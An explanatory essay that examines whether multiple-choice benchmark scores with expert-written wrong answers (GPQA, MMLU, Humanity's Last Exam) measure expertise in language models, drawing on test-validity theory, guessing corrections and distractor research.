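# Does Multiple-Choice Accuracy with Expert-Written Wrong Answers Measure Expertise in Language Models?

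## What is being claimed when a multiple-choice score is read as expertise?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks resemble university or professional exams. The model is given a specialist question and several possible answers, and must pick the only right one. In more demanding benchmarks, such as GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, experts in the field wrote both the questions and the wrong answers, which they tried to make tempting.

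Most readers take a percentage score on a multiple-choice test as a statement about what the model knows. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that AI researchers mostly treat benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that does well on mathematics problems is said to have mathematical reasoning. By the same reasoning, a model that does well on questions written by chemists has a chemist's expertise. That conclusion combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

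### An item and its parts

In testing, an item is a question together with its answer options. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) gives a school-level example. The question, or stem, asks what heat, light and sound are all different forms of. The options are fuel, energy, matter and electricity. Energy is the key, the option the test's writers count as correct, and the other three are distractors.

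An item's difficulty depends on its options as much as on its stem, which is why benchmark builders pay experts to write wrong answers. A pupil with only a hazy idea that heat and light have something to do with power could easily choose "electricity" or "fuel". If those two options were "Tuesday" and "Belgium", the same pupil would get the item right without having learned anything.

There are good reasons to use multiple-choice tests. As Balepur and colleagues recount, the format dates from 1914, when Frederick Kelly proposed it as an efficient measure of reading comprehension. The US Army tried it at scale in 1917, and automatic scoring later spread it to schools and admissions offices. Its original advantages still hold for language models. Scoring is cheap because a few lines of code can compare the chosen letter with the key, and no specialist has to read the answers. It is also objective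 in the narrow sense that two graders with the same key will give the same mark. Anyone with the items can rerun the test on next month's model. A long list of short items can also cover far more of a subject than a handful of essays, and for some jobs, such as judging which of two answers is better, picking from a list is close to the real task. Free response, where the model writes its own answer without seeing options, loses much of this convenience because a person or program has to judge whether the answer is right.

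### Chance level and the correction for guessing

Accuracy is the share of items on which the test-taker picks the correct answer. The chance level is the average accuracy from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. An accuracy of 40% on a four-option test is therefore only 15 percentage points above chance.

The standard correction takes out the lucky guesses. Write m for accuracy, n for the number of options and k for the share of items whose answer the test-taker truly knows. Suppose that whoever does not know the answer guesses blindly among all n options. Then accuracy has two parts, the known items plus a fraction 1/n of the rest:

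m = k + (1 − k)/n

Solving for k gives

k = (m − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With four options, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and with ten options it corresponds to knowing about 67%. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching module for examiners, gives an older form of the rule, which divides the number of wrong answers by n − 1 and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. Someone with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on a five-option test scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. When nobody leaves blanks, dividing this score by the number of items gives exactly k, the proportion known.

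The correction formula assumes blind guessing, which Frary calls simplistic. In his example, an examinee knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three yields 5 right answers on average, so the corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 points. That score implies that the examinee knows 11% of the answers, when the true figure is zero. If the examinee can rule out two wrong options on each item, the implied figure rises to 33%.

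Misinformation biases the correction in the opposite direction. A test-taker who firmly holds the false belief behind a distractor will choose it every time and score below chance, which makes k negative. Expert-written distractors are designed to attract people with such beliefs, so on these tests the correction can err in either direction, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. The *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, from the American testing organisation ETS, lists other problems, including habits of favouring certain answer positions. Frary concludes that "correction for guessing" is a misnomer and that corrected scores do not approximate what the same people would get on a fill-in-the-blank test.

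The formula is still useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. It cannot change the ranking of models that answer every item on the same test, because it applies the same increasing linear function to every model's score.

### From a percentage to professional work

Even if guessing were no problem, it would take many steps to get from "picked the key on 85% of these items" to "has expert knowledge." Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed treating any interpretation of a test score as an argument, a chain of inferences from the score to a conclusion, with each inference resting on assumptions. People rarely state such assumptions when they report a score. Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide who may take calculus. The practice makes sense only if calculus requires algebra, the test measures the algebra that calculus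 requires, the pass mark is in the right place, and, less obviously, the remedial course for those who fail actually teaches them algebra.

The argument that a language model has expertise starts from its correct choices on a particular set of items. Counting those choices as knowledge already assumes that the answer keys are right, that the wording of the options does not give the answers away, and that the test is free of contamination (the presence of its items in the model's training data). Evidence for these assumptions would come, respectively, from independent experts re-answering the items, trials in which the model sees the options without the question, and searches of the training data.

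The next step is to generalize from these items to the whole domain. Frary illustrates this with a spelling test in which 100 words are drawn at random from a list of 1,000 and dictated to a pupil. If the pupil spells 85 correctly, we can estimate that the pupil can spell 850 of the words on the list. The estimate is sound because the list exists and the draw was random. Nobody has a list of everything an organic chemist knows. The nearest substitute is to write items that cover the field in sensible proportions, following a plan that specialists accept, with enough items to limit the effect of luck, and then to check that scores are similar on a new set written by someone else.

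Reading a multiple-choice score as expertise also assumes that a model that can recognise an answer could produce it unaided. If Frary's dictation became a multiple-choice spelling test, scores would tend to rise, partly through guessing and partly because people can recognise correct spellings that they could not have written. Frary points out that no theory predicts how large this effect will be, so one has to measure it by experiment. For models, that means asking the same questions without the options. The difference matters in practice because people seldom give a chatbot a list of candidate answers. Balepur and colleagues estimate from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users ask the model to evaluate or compare something in only 7.2% of requests, while 71% of the tasks that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 were multiple choice.

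The last and largest inference is that a model that produces correct answers will also do good professional work. A doctor has to find out what is wrong with a patient who describes it badly, whereas the writer of an exam question has already gathered the relevant facts. Testing this inference requires a criterion, meaning a measure of the real performance that the score is supposed to predict, such as the quality of diagnoses or of finished contracts. Researchers can then check whether higher-scoring models do better on that measure, or try a model out in the work itself.

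Even good evidence of that sort does not determine how a score should be used. In *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, Cook and Hatala (2016) treat that decision as a separate inference and compare it with the use of a blood test. The prostate-specific antigen test is strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and often does not improve outcomes. It remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Similarly, a benchmark score might be adequate for choosing between two models but not for deciding to let either work unsupervised.

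Kane advises focusing on the most doubtful assumptions, and warns that without such a rule people collect whatever evidence is convenient. For expert-written benchmarks, the convenient evidence is about the items (who wrote them, whether other experts agree with the answer key). The most serious doubts are probably about later steps in the argument from score to expertise.

### Construct validity

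Psychologists who wanted to measure anxiety or intelligence had no independent standard to check their tests against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct, meaning one that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about that attribute. They held that researchers must investigate it whenever no criterion or agreed body of content fully defines the quality being measured, which seems clearly true of expertise.

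A test has content validity when its items are a fair sample of the material the tester cares about. It has predictive validity when its scores correlate with a criterion measured later. If the criterion is measured at about the same time, as when a school checks a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, Cronbach and Meehl speak of concurrent validity. A test has convergent validity when it agrees with other tests of the same construct, preferably ones that work differently, and discriminant validity when it agrees less with tests of something else.

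Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this last pair of ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of which test capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning. They checked how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranks the models. Capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as strongly as those with the same label, so a "knowledge" score and a "reasoning" score may not be separate measurements. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as the way of scoring answers, agreed more than benchmarks that shared a concept. The agreement across labels could arise because better models are better at everything, and rankings alone cannot rule this out. Even then, a high score in one specialist field would be rather weak evidence of anything particular to that field.

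Later theorists combined the kinds of validity into one. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a property of the meaning people give to a score, not of the test itself. On this view, anyone who asks whether GPQA is valid has to add "as evidence of what". Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test may be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, as an exam on drug doses misses bedside judgement. Or scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, for instance because the format contains clues or some test-takers already know the material. Both faults can occur in the same test. Cook and Hatala add that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, setting and group in which someone collected it, so decades of research on medical students do not by themselves justify conclusions about a model that sits the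 same exam.

Cronbach and Meehl noted that a criterion can be worse than the test it is supposed to check. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, but before long they trusted them more than their own sense of heat. If a benchmark and a panel of human judges disagree about a model, the panel may be wrong.

### How often benchmark builders make the case

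Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how much of this reasoning appears in published work. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dating from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a small language model cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

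Multiple choice appeared at least in part in 40.0% of the benchmarks and was the only format in 18.5%. Free response was somewhat more common, appearing in part in 46.4%. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, but this could be as little as an argument that the design better captured users' intentions. About a third compared results with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 31.2% compared them with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison most needed to support a claim about professional work.

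Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A model that gets 70% of 200 items right has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way from the limited number of items alone, so a lead of two or three points over another model on such a test may be due to chance.

The review has limits. In a sample of 46 articles that were each coded by two reviewers, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The search left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist journals, where some medical and legal benchmarks appear. The 53.4% and 16.0% figures combine all formats, so they do not show whether multiple-choice benchmarks do better or worse than the rest.

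These figures show that in nearly half of the articles, anyone who wants to read the score as a capability has to supply the argument for doing so. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further than the figures support when it concludes that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. Lacking evidence of validity is different from lacking validity. A benchmark whose builders never argued for its validity may still track the ability they had in mind, just as an unchecked thermometer may be accurate.

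## How are wrong answers built from common misconceptions?

In the physics education literature, a misconception is a false belief that many learners share and that leads them to a predictable wrong answer. In the 1980s, physics educators started drawing wrong answers from students' errors instead of relying on a test writer's sense of where people make mistakes. They asked students questions without options, sorted the errors, turned the frequent ones into distractors (wrong options), and tried the resulting test on more students.

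### Collecting the errors

Students come to their first physics course with beliefs from everyday life, such as the belief that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it. In *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*, Halloun and Hestenes (1985) describe a test of such beliefs, which they developed at Arizona State University. They chose questions that would bring out misconceptions known from earlier research, and first had students write their own answers. They then used the most common errors as the wrong options in the final version. More than 1,000 students took some version of the test over three years.

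The researchers then checked whether students understood the options as physicists did. Eleven graduate students took the test and agreed on the correct answer to every question. Interviews with 22 beginners showed that they understood the questions and the options. The researchers also searched the answers of 31 students with A grades for errors that bad wording might have caused, and found none. In interviews, students nearly always repeated their written answers and did not easily change them when questioned, so the options seem to have matched real beliefs. Scores before the course correlated at about 0.56 with later exam totals, which gives the test some predictive validity.

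*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents the best-known concept inventory, a type of test that covers a few basic ideas and offers known misconceptions as distractors. The paper lists 28 misconceptions and the options that suggest each one. Two examples are that heavier objects fall faster and that the heavier object in a collision exerts the greater force. Physics professors tended to find the questions trivial until they saw their own students' results. In regular Arizona high-school courses, 612 students averaged 27% before instruction and 48% after it, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

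Swackhamer interviewed 20 students and found that even here, those who did not understand the relevant concept fairly often chose the right option for a wrong reason, though those who understood it rarely chose a wrong one. Hestenes and his co-authors therefore treat a score below about 80% as an upper limit on what a student understands. Good distractors reveal a misconception only when it leads to a wrong answer.

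Sadler (1998), in *Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science*, applied the approach to astronomy and called the result distractor-driven testing. His team searched published studies of children's ideas, interviewed students and gave them open-ended tests. Each of the 47 items had one correct answer and four misconceptions, all of similar length and with little jargon. In one item, students had to choose the main reason why summer is hotter than winter. Twelve percent of students in grades 8 to 12 chose the correct answer, that the sun is higher in the sky. Another 45% chose the earth's changing distance from the sun, and 36% chose the changing distance between the sun and the northern hemisphere. Every astronomy professor and graduate student who took the test got the item right.

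That 12% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and correcting for guessing gives minus 10%, which is a fair sign that the distractors are drawing students away from the correct answer. The method has since spread to other subjects. For example, Herrmann-Abell and DeBoer used 91 chemistry items with 13,360 students in *Using distractor-driven standards-based multiple-choice assessments and Rasch modeling*.

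A set of options can also omit errors that students make. Rebello and Zollman (2004), in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, gave 238 students at Kansas State University four questions from the inventory, two with options and two without. On three of the questions, the share of correct answers differed by no more than seven percentage points between the formats, but the errors matched less well. For one question, 28% of the written answers expressed an idea that none of the five options contained. When Rebello and Zollman offered such missing ideas as distractors, a sizeable share of students chose them.

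The result was different for the fourth question, about a car pushing a truck, which 42% of students answered correctly without options and 22% with them. But the open version broke the problem into several smaller questions, which may have helped students, so the gap does not by itself show that the distractors misled anyone.

### Distractor analysis, with an invented item

After a trial, test developers tally which candidates chose each answer. In this invented example, 200 candidates answer the following question: "You throw a ball straight up, and air resistance is negligible. What is the ball's acceleration at its highest point?"

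| Option | Belief behind it | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 m/s² downward (key) | Gravity acts equally throughout the flight | 120 | 60% |
| Zero | The ball is not moving, so it is not accelerating | 50 | 25% |
| 2 m/s² upward | Some of the throw's upward push is left in the ball | 26 | 13% |
| 4.9 m/s² downward | Gravity is weaker at the top and grows as the ball falls | 4 | 2% |

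All three false beliefs have counterparts in the list by Hestenes and colleagues. "Zero" comes from confusing velocity with acceleration. The upward value comes from the old idea of impetus, a supply of push that a thrown object carries and gradually uses up. The last option comes from the belief that gravity increases as things fall. But a student's answer doesn't always show which belief they hold. A student who thinks that gravity takes over only after the throw's push has run out might also answer "zero".

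The facility of an item is the share of candidates who answer it correctly, here 120/200, or 0.60. The discrimination index shows whether strong candidates do better on the item than weak ones. To compute it, the developer ranks everyone by total test score and takes the top and bottom 27%, which makes 54 people in each group. Suppose that 45 of the top group and 18 of the bottom group chose the key:

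D = (45 − 18)/54 = 0.50

The index runs from −1 to 1, and 0.50 is high. A value near zero means the item does not separate strong candidates from weak ones, and a negative value often points to a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

A common rule of thumb requires each distractor to attract at least about 5% of candidates. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, note that the usual guidelines exempt very easy items, those that more than 90% of candidates answer correctly. This is because if 92% choose the correct answer, the remaining 8% cannot give even two distractors 5% each. In the invented item, 5% is ten people. Two of the distractors pass easily, but only four people chose the last one, so a developer would replace or drop it.

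The implausible option also distorts the correction for guessing. The formula implies that 47% of candidates know the answer if guessers choose among all four options, but only 40% if every guesser can rule out the implausible one.

Some of the most carefully researched questions in the field look poor by the 5% rule. Two of the four distractors on the seasons question drew only 3% each. On Sadler's question about the cause of day and night, three of the four fell below 5%, and the one about clouds blocking the sun drew almost nobody. Those ideas came from interviews with younger children, and teenagers had mostly given them up, so whether a distractor works depends on who is taking the test.

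A subtler problem with the discrimination index is that students with misconceptions are not always the lower-ability ones. Rodriguez, Kettler and Elliott (2014), in *Distractor Functioning in Modified Items for Test Accessibility*, write that effective distractors should attract both groups. Sadler estimated how the probability of choosing each answer changes with a student's overall level in astronomy. On 45 of his 47 items, the probability of choosing the correct answer fell before it rose as level increased, so middling students did worse than weak ones. On the seasons item, the dip covers much of the high-school range. His explanation is that students often go from having no idea to holding a definite wrong idea before they reach the scientific one.

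These findings need some caution because the estimates for the weakest tenth of students are imprecise and the study did not follow individuals long enough to observe students' whole progression. Still, mechanically deleting items with low discrimination will tend to remove the ones that detect half-knowledge. Sadler cites earlier work by Narode, who suspected that standardised tests leave out misconception items for this reason. Losing those items would weaken a test of expertise, which should distinguish half-knowledge from expertise.

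### Three options or more, and "none of the above"

Plausible wrong answers are hard to find, and most items on ordinary exams have only one or two distractors that pass the 5% rule. Haladyna and Downing (1993), in *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?*, observed that textbooks often recommended four or five options and most American testing programmes used that many, although reviews of the research pointed to three. A later meta-analysis by Michael Rodriguez, covering 80 years of studies, also favoured three. He recommends one correct option and two plausible distractors, because further options do little for the test's statistics and are typically implausible (quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?*, 2018).

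That advice partly reflects the limits of human candidates, who need time to read each option. A language model needs little more computation to read ten options than three, so a benchmark builder has more reason to add options and lower the score expected from guessing. But the extra distractors help only if they are plausible. If seven of ten options are obviously wrong, a moderately informed test-taker can rule them out and has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

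*A Systematic Assessment of 'None of the Above' on Multiple Choice Tests* (Pachai, DiBattista and Kim, 2015) found that some guidelines discourage using "none of the above" as the last option while others recommend it, and that experiments had given mixed results. There is more agreement that the option makes items harder. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* derives this from an idealised model of test-taking and reports that virtually all published experiments found the same. *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items* compared three versions of a test with 128 students and found that the option raised difficulty without significantly changing discrimination or reliability.

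Sadler raises a stronger objection to using "none of the above" in tests built on misconceptions: it lets students avoid choosing the idea closest to their own, which is what the test is meant to reveal. The option can also give credit for a wrong belief. If it replaced the correct answer in the ball item, a student who believed that the acceleration was 20 m/s² downward would get the mark.

Models have trouble with this kind of option too. Song and Park tested three small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on questions where the words "No Answer" replaced the correct answer and counted as correct. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, average accuracy dropped from 60.2% to 17.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The models usually chose a distractor instead. They had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so the result may be weak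 evidence about current models that work through a problem first.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced *TruthfulQA* (2021) to test language models on popular misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. One question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through your digestive system, but according to folklore, a watermelon will grow in your stomach. Lin and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to continue human text may learn such falsehoods because people often write them, and they called the resulting errors imitative falsehoods.

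TruthfulQA began with questions that its authors expected some people to answer falsely. They tried these on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and threw out most of those it consistently got right, which left 437. Drawing on that experience, they wrote another 380 without first testing them on the model. They also wrote sets of true and false answers to each question, rather than collecting wrong answers from learners, and used these as the options for a multiple-choice version. Like the concept inventories, the procedure started from a list of known false beliefs, but its trials used a language model instead of people.

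In the main version of TruthfulQA, where models wrote their own answers, the best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human baseline. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. Lin and colleagues then changed a few words in many of the questions so that the popular falsehood no longer applied, and larger models did better on these controls. This is fairly good evidence that the false beliefs themselves were misleading the models, and not just difficult or odd wording. However, the models date from 2021, and Lin and colleagues filtered questions against GPT-3, which made the test harder for GPT-3. The multiple-choice version also contained shortcuts to the correct answer.

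### Distractors from experts, from models and from models' errors

Expert distractors cost money, so many test builders now ask a language model to write them. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) compared model-written distractors with human-written ones. They used exam questions from university courses in biopsychology and immunopharmacology, plus SciQ, a public set of school science questions. They gave five open models each question with its correct answer and asked for "good distractors". The models' distractors resembled one another's but seldom matched the human ones. The university exams were private, so the models could not have copied those distractors from their training data, and they evidently did not come up with many of them independently.

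Zotos and colleagues also looked for a flaw that a human writer would hardly notice. Using an item's options without its question, they retrieved the five most closely related Wikipedia passages and counted how many were closest in meaning to each option. Always choosing the option with the most passages beat guessing on all the human-written sets. The largest gain, 9.0 percentage points, was on SciQ, where crowd workers wrote the distractors with some help from software. On the three sets written for university courses, the gains were 0.9, 2.4 and 5.9 points.

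The results for model-written distractors depended on which model wrote them. The gain was as high as 14 points with distractors from Alibaba's Qwen models, but close to zero or negative with those from Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Using a model instead of experts to write distractors can therefore strengthen this clue or remove it.

People do not seem to notice the clue. When 106 participants saw only the options and guessed which term most people would recognise, their choices were not positively related to how common the options were in Wikipedia, and in some sets the relation was negative. The measure, taken from the options alone, also did not predict which exam items students found easy. A distractor can therefore look fine to human reviewers and still differ from the key in a way that a system trained on text could detect. Zotos and colleagues did not test whether models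 use this difference when they answer.

The quality of generated distractors is hard to judge in general. *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery, 2025) found no agreement on how to evaluate them, and some of the methods in use do not match how distractors perform in real exams. Builders of model benchmarks can instead check whether a test with generated distractors ranks models in the same order as an expert-made test. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with ten models. Its system selects existing questions and answers relevant to a chosen field, and a language model adds the distractors. The resulting rankings correlated with those from expert-curated chemistry benchmarks at between 0.42 and 0.89, depending on the branch of chemistry. Rankings from GPQA, which has expert-written distractors,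 correlated with those from the same benchmarks at only 0.03 to 0.72. But GPQA covers science broadly, whereas the system chose questions to fit each branch, so its higher correlations may have nothing to do with the distractors.

Wrong answers can also come from models' own mistakes. Applying Halloun and Hestenes's method directly to models would mean giving them the questions without options and using their frequent wrong answers as distractors. A related early example is HellaSwag (2019), a benchmark in which a model must choose the sensible continuation of a short description of an everyday activity. Zellers and colleagues generated wrong endings with one language model and kept those that another model failed to identify as machine-written. People found the items easy, but the models of the time did badly.

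Such distractors may not stay difficult for long. When Song and Park blanked out the description and left only the endings, their three small models still chose the right one 58% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Endings selected to fool a 2019 model apparently contain patterns that later models can detect. Fairness is also an issue, since a test built from one model's mistakes is likely to be harder for that model and closely related ones than for others.

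### Whether a model falls for what students fall for

Students believe that distance from the sun causes the seasons partly because being near a fire feels warm. A language model lacks that experience. It was trained on text from many people who repeat the mistake and many textbooks that correct it, so it may give the textbook answer. Conversely, a model could choose an option because of its phrasing even though no student would consider it. An expert who writes wrong answers with students in mind is therefore assuming that models make similar mistakes, and this assumption needs testing.

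Song and Park offer some of the most direct evidence on whether human-written wrong answers affect models. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and replaced all the wrong answers with the names of unrelated cities. Average accuracy rose from 60.2% to 98.6% on MMLU, from 73.3% to 98.5% on HellaSwag, and to over 99% on two easier tests, ARC and CommonsenseQA. The models could almost always pick the correct answer when it was the only option on topic, and in that sense the original wrong answers were responsible for nearly all the errors.

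This does not show that the misconceptions made the items harder. City names are so far off topic that a test-taker can pick the correct answer to most items without knowing the subject, just as "Tuesday" and "Belgium" would give away the answer to a question about energy. Separating the two explanations would require another version with wrong answers that are on topic but that no learner is known to believe. If models' accuracy were as low on that version as on the original, the misconceptions would not be adding any difficulty for them.

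The city names also helped find faulty items, because if models still fail when the alternatives are absurd, the question or the key may be wrong. Thirty such items remained, and human reviewers traced the failures on 21 of them to the replacement itself. Most of these were negative questions, such as "all of the following except", to which a city name can be a correct answer. The other nine looked like possible faults in the benchmark, including three wrong keys. Song and Park also checked the method on 373 MMLU items that experts had already reviewed, nine of which the experts considered flawed. The method flagged two items, both among those nine, and missed the other seven.

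Their audit also has a counterpart to distractor analysis that needs no candidates. A language model assigns a probability to each answer letter, and the probability left over after its first choice shows which other options it considered likely. Song and Park measure how evenly the remainder is spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the leftover probability that go to the options the model did not choose, and n is the number of options, then

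H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …) / log₂(n − 1)

H is 1 when the remaining options share the leftover probability equally and 0 when one option takes all of it. If a model gave each option in the ball item a probability equal to the share of the 200 invented candidates who chose it, the leftover shares would be 62.5%, 32.5% and 5%, and H would be about 0.74. The average H on the benchmark was between 0.49 and 0.57 for the three small models.

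The H values of individual items had a near-zero correlation between models, so an item whose distractors compete closely in one model may have only one strong distractor in another. Part of this is probably noise, because a confident model leaves very little probability to divide among the distractors, and Song and Park ran compressed versions of the models. But if the items with several competitive distractors differ from model to model, there is little reason to expect a count taken among students to apply to models.

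To find out whether a wrong answer works on models, test writers have to count how often models choose it, and repeat the count as models change. The strongest models provide little data for this, because a model that answers 95% of items correctly chooses a wrong answer on only 5%, and those few choices are spread over all the wrong answers in the test.

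## How are expert-written benchmarks made, and what do models score on them?

Benchmark builders collect multiple-choice questions from exams written for people, pay experts to write new ones, or rework existing questions with help from a language model. The questions differ in who wrote the wrong answers, whom those answers were meant to mislead, and how carefully the answer keys were checked.

### Exam questions and reworked questions

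MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the best-known collection of exam questions. Released in 2020, it has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, report that graduate and undergraduate students gathered the questions from free online sources and that MMLU's creators documented the procedure poorly. The creators estimated expert accuracy at about 90%, based partly on the scores of top exam candidates. GPT-3, the best model at the time, scored 44%.

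MedQA is a similar benchmark for medicine, with questions from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on the American questions in 2023, and later models have passed 90%. Exam writers aimed the distractors at medical students. Many of the questions circulate online with their answers, so models may have been trained on them.

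When models began to do well on MMLU, other researchers used models to make it harder. MMLU-Pro (2024) has 12,000 items in 14 subjects, most with ten options. It took many of its questions from MMLU, dropped those that most of a panel of models answered correctly, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong answers, which experts then reviewed. SuperGPQA (2025), which is separate from GPQA, applies the approach to 26,529 items in 285 graduate disciplines. Annotators took questions from textbooks and exam sites, and models helped to rewrite them, add wrong answers and remove weak items.

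MMLU-Pro's added difficulty lasted about two years. GPT-4o, the best model when the benchmark was released, scored about 73%. The top models now score about 91% on it, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results. On SuperGPQA, the best model at release, DeepSeek-R1, scored about 62%.

### Making GPQA

GPQA (2023) stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Its builders wanted questions that experts could answer but clever people outside the field could not, even with a search engine. David Rein, its first author, describes the work in a blog post for NYU.

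An expert in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each question, with four options. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it, and the writer could then revise it. Another expert answered the revised version. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried each question and could use the web freely. Rein roughly estimated 30 minutes for writing, 15 for each expert check and 20 for each outside attempt, or two hours per question at nearly $100 an hour. But the outsiders averaged more than 35 minutes per question, partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers. The whole dataset cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

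One sample question on the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, is about two chemists leaving a synthesis lab. One says that the day went badly because "my compounds are on top of each other," and the test-taker has to choose what this most likely means. The correct answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists often separate mixtures by chromatography, in which compounds of similar polarity travel about the same distance and end up as overlapping spots. The wrong answers are that the compounds have similar boiling points, have similar optical rotations, or are sticking to each other through weak forces. An outsider who took the phrase literally might well choose the last one, though someone who has run such a separation probably wouldn't.

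The outsiders were included to catch questions that anyone could look up. If a biologist can answer a physics question after half an hour of searching, it measures search skill. The outsiders' accuracy was 34%, according to the description of the benchmark in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026). Blind guessing would have given 25%.

The standard version of GPQA has 448 items, but almost every score that companies now publish comes from a subset of 198 called Diamond. A question entered Diamond if it passed two tests:

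- Both experts chose the key, or one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake.
- No more than one of the three outsiders chose the key.

### What the human baselines mean

Across all the questions Rein's team collected, the experts who checked them chose the keyed answer 65% of the time. The team then read every response from the other 35%. In a quarter of those cases, the expert had described their mistake, such as a calculation error. Counting these cases as agreement adds about 9 points (0.25 × 35) and gives the second figure people often quote, 74%.

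Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the results page of another testing company, reports that Diamond has 198 questions, on which experts score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%. Neither accuracy figure describes Diamond. The 34% cannot be right because at most one in three non-experts chose the correct answer to any Diamond question, so their accuracy cannot exceed 33.3%.

Calculating the same people's accuracy on Diamond alone would not help much, because its items were selected using their answers. Suppose that all three outsiders guess blindly on every question, so their accuracy over the full collection is 25%. The chance that none of them is right on a given item is 0.75³, or about 0.42, and the chance that exactly one is right is 3 × 0.25 × 0.75², which is also about 0.42. The selection rule keeps only the items in these two equally likely cases. Selection alone therefore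 lowers the guessers' accuracy to about 17%, halfway between zero and one third.

Selection raises the experts' measured accuracy. Suppose all questions were equally hard and every expert had a 65% chance of answering each one correctly. If the builders kept only the items that both checkers got right, the checkers would score 100% on those items, but a third expert would still average 65%. Real questions differ in difficulty and clarity, so selection does favour items that experts can answer, and a new expert would probably score above 65% on Diamond. The answers used to choose the items can't show how far above. A usable baseline needs experts who had no part in the selection.

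People often say that models "beat PhDs" on GPQA, usually by comparing a model's score on Diamond with the experts' 65% on the full collection. The full collection was harder and messier than Diamond, and included questions with no correct answer.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its filter

The other large commissioned test is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the test. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote its 2,500 public questions, 41% of them in mathematics. A $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

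Only 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. The rest require a short exact answer, such as a number, so a model's overall score is mostly a free-response score. Models did better on the multiple-choice part.

Contributors had to test their questions on the leading models of late 2024 before a human reviewer saw them. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without images also went to two more OpenAI models. An exact-answer question advanced to human review only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could advance if at most one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Two rounds of human review then produced the final set.

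This filter largely explains the first scores. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0% on questions selected because both models had failed them. The builders say the low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero mean little. GPT-5, which played no part in the filtering, gives a better idea of the test's difficulty. It scored 25.3% in 2025.

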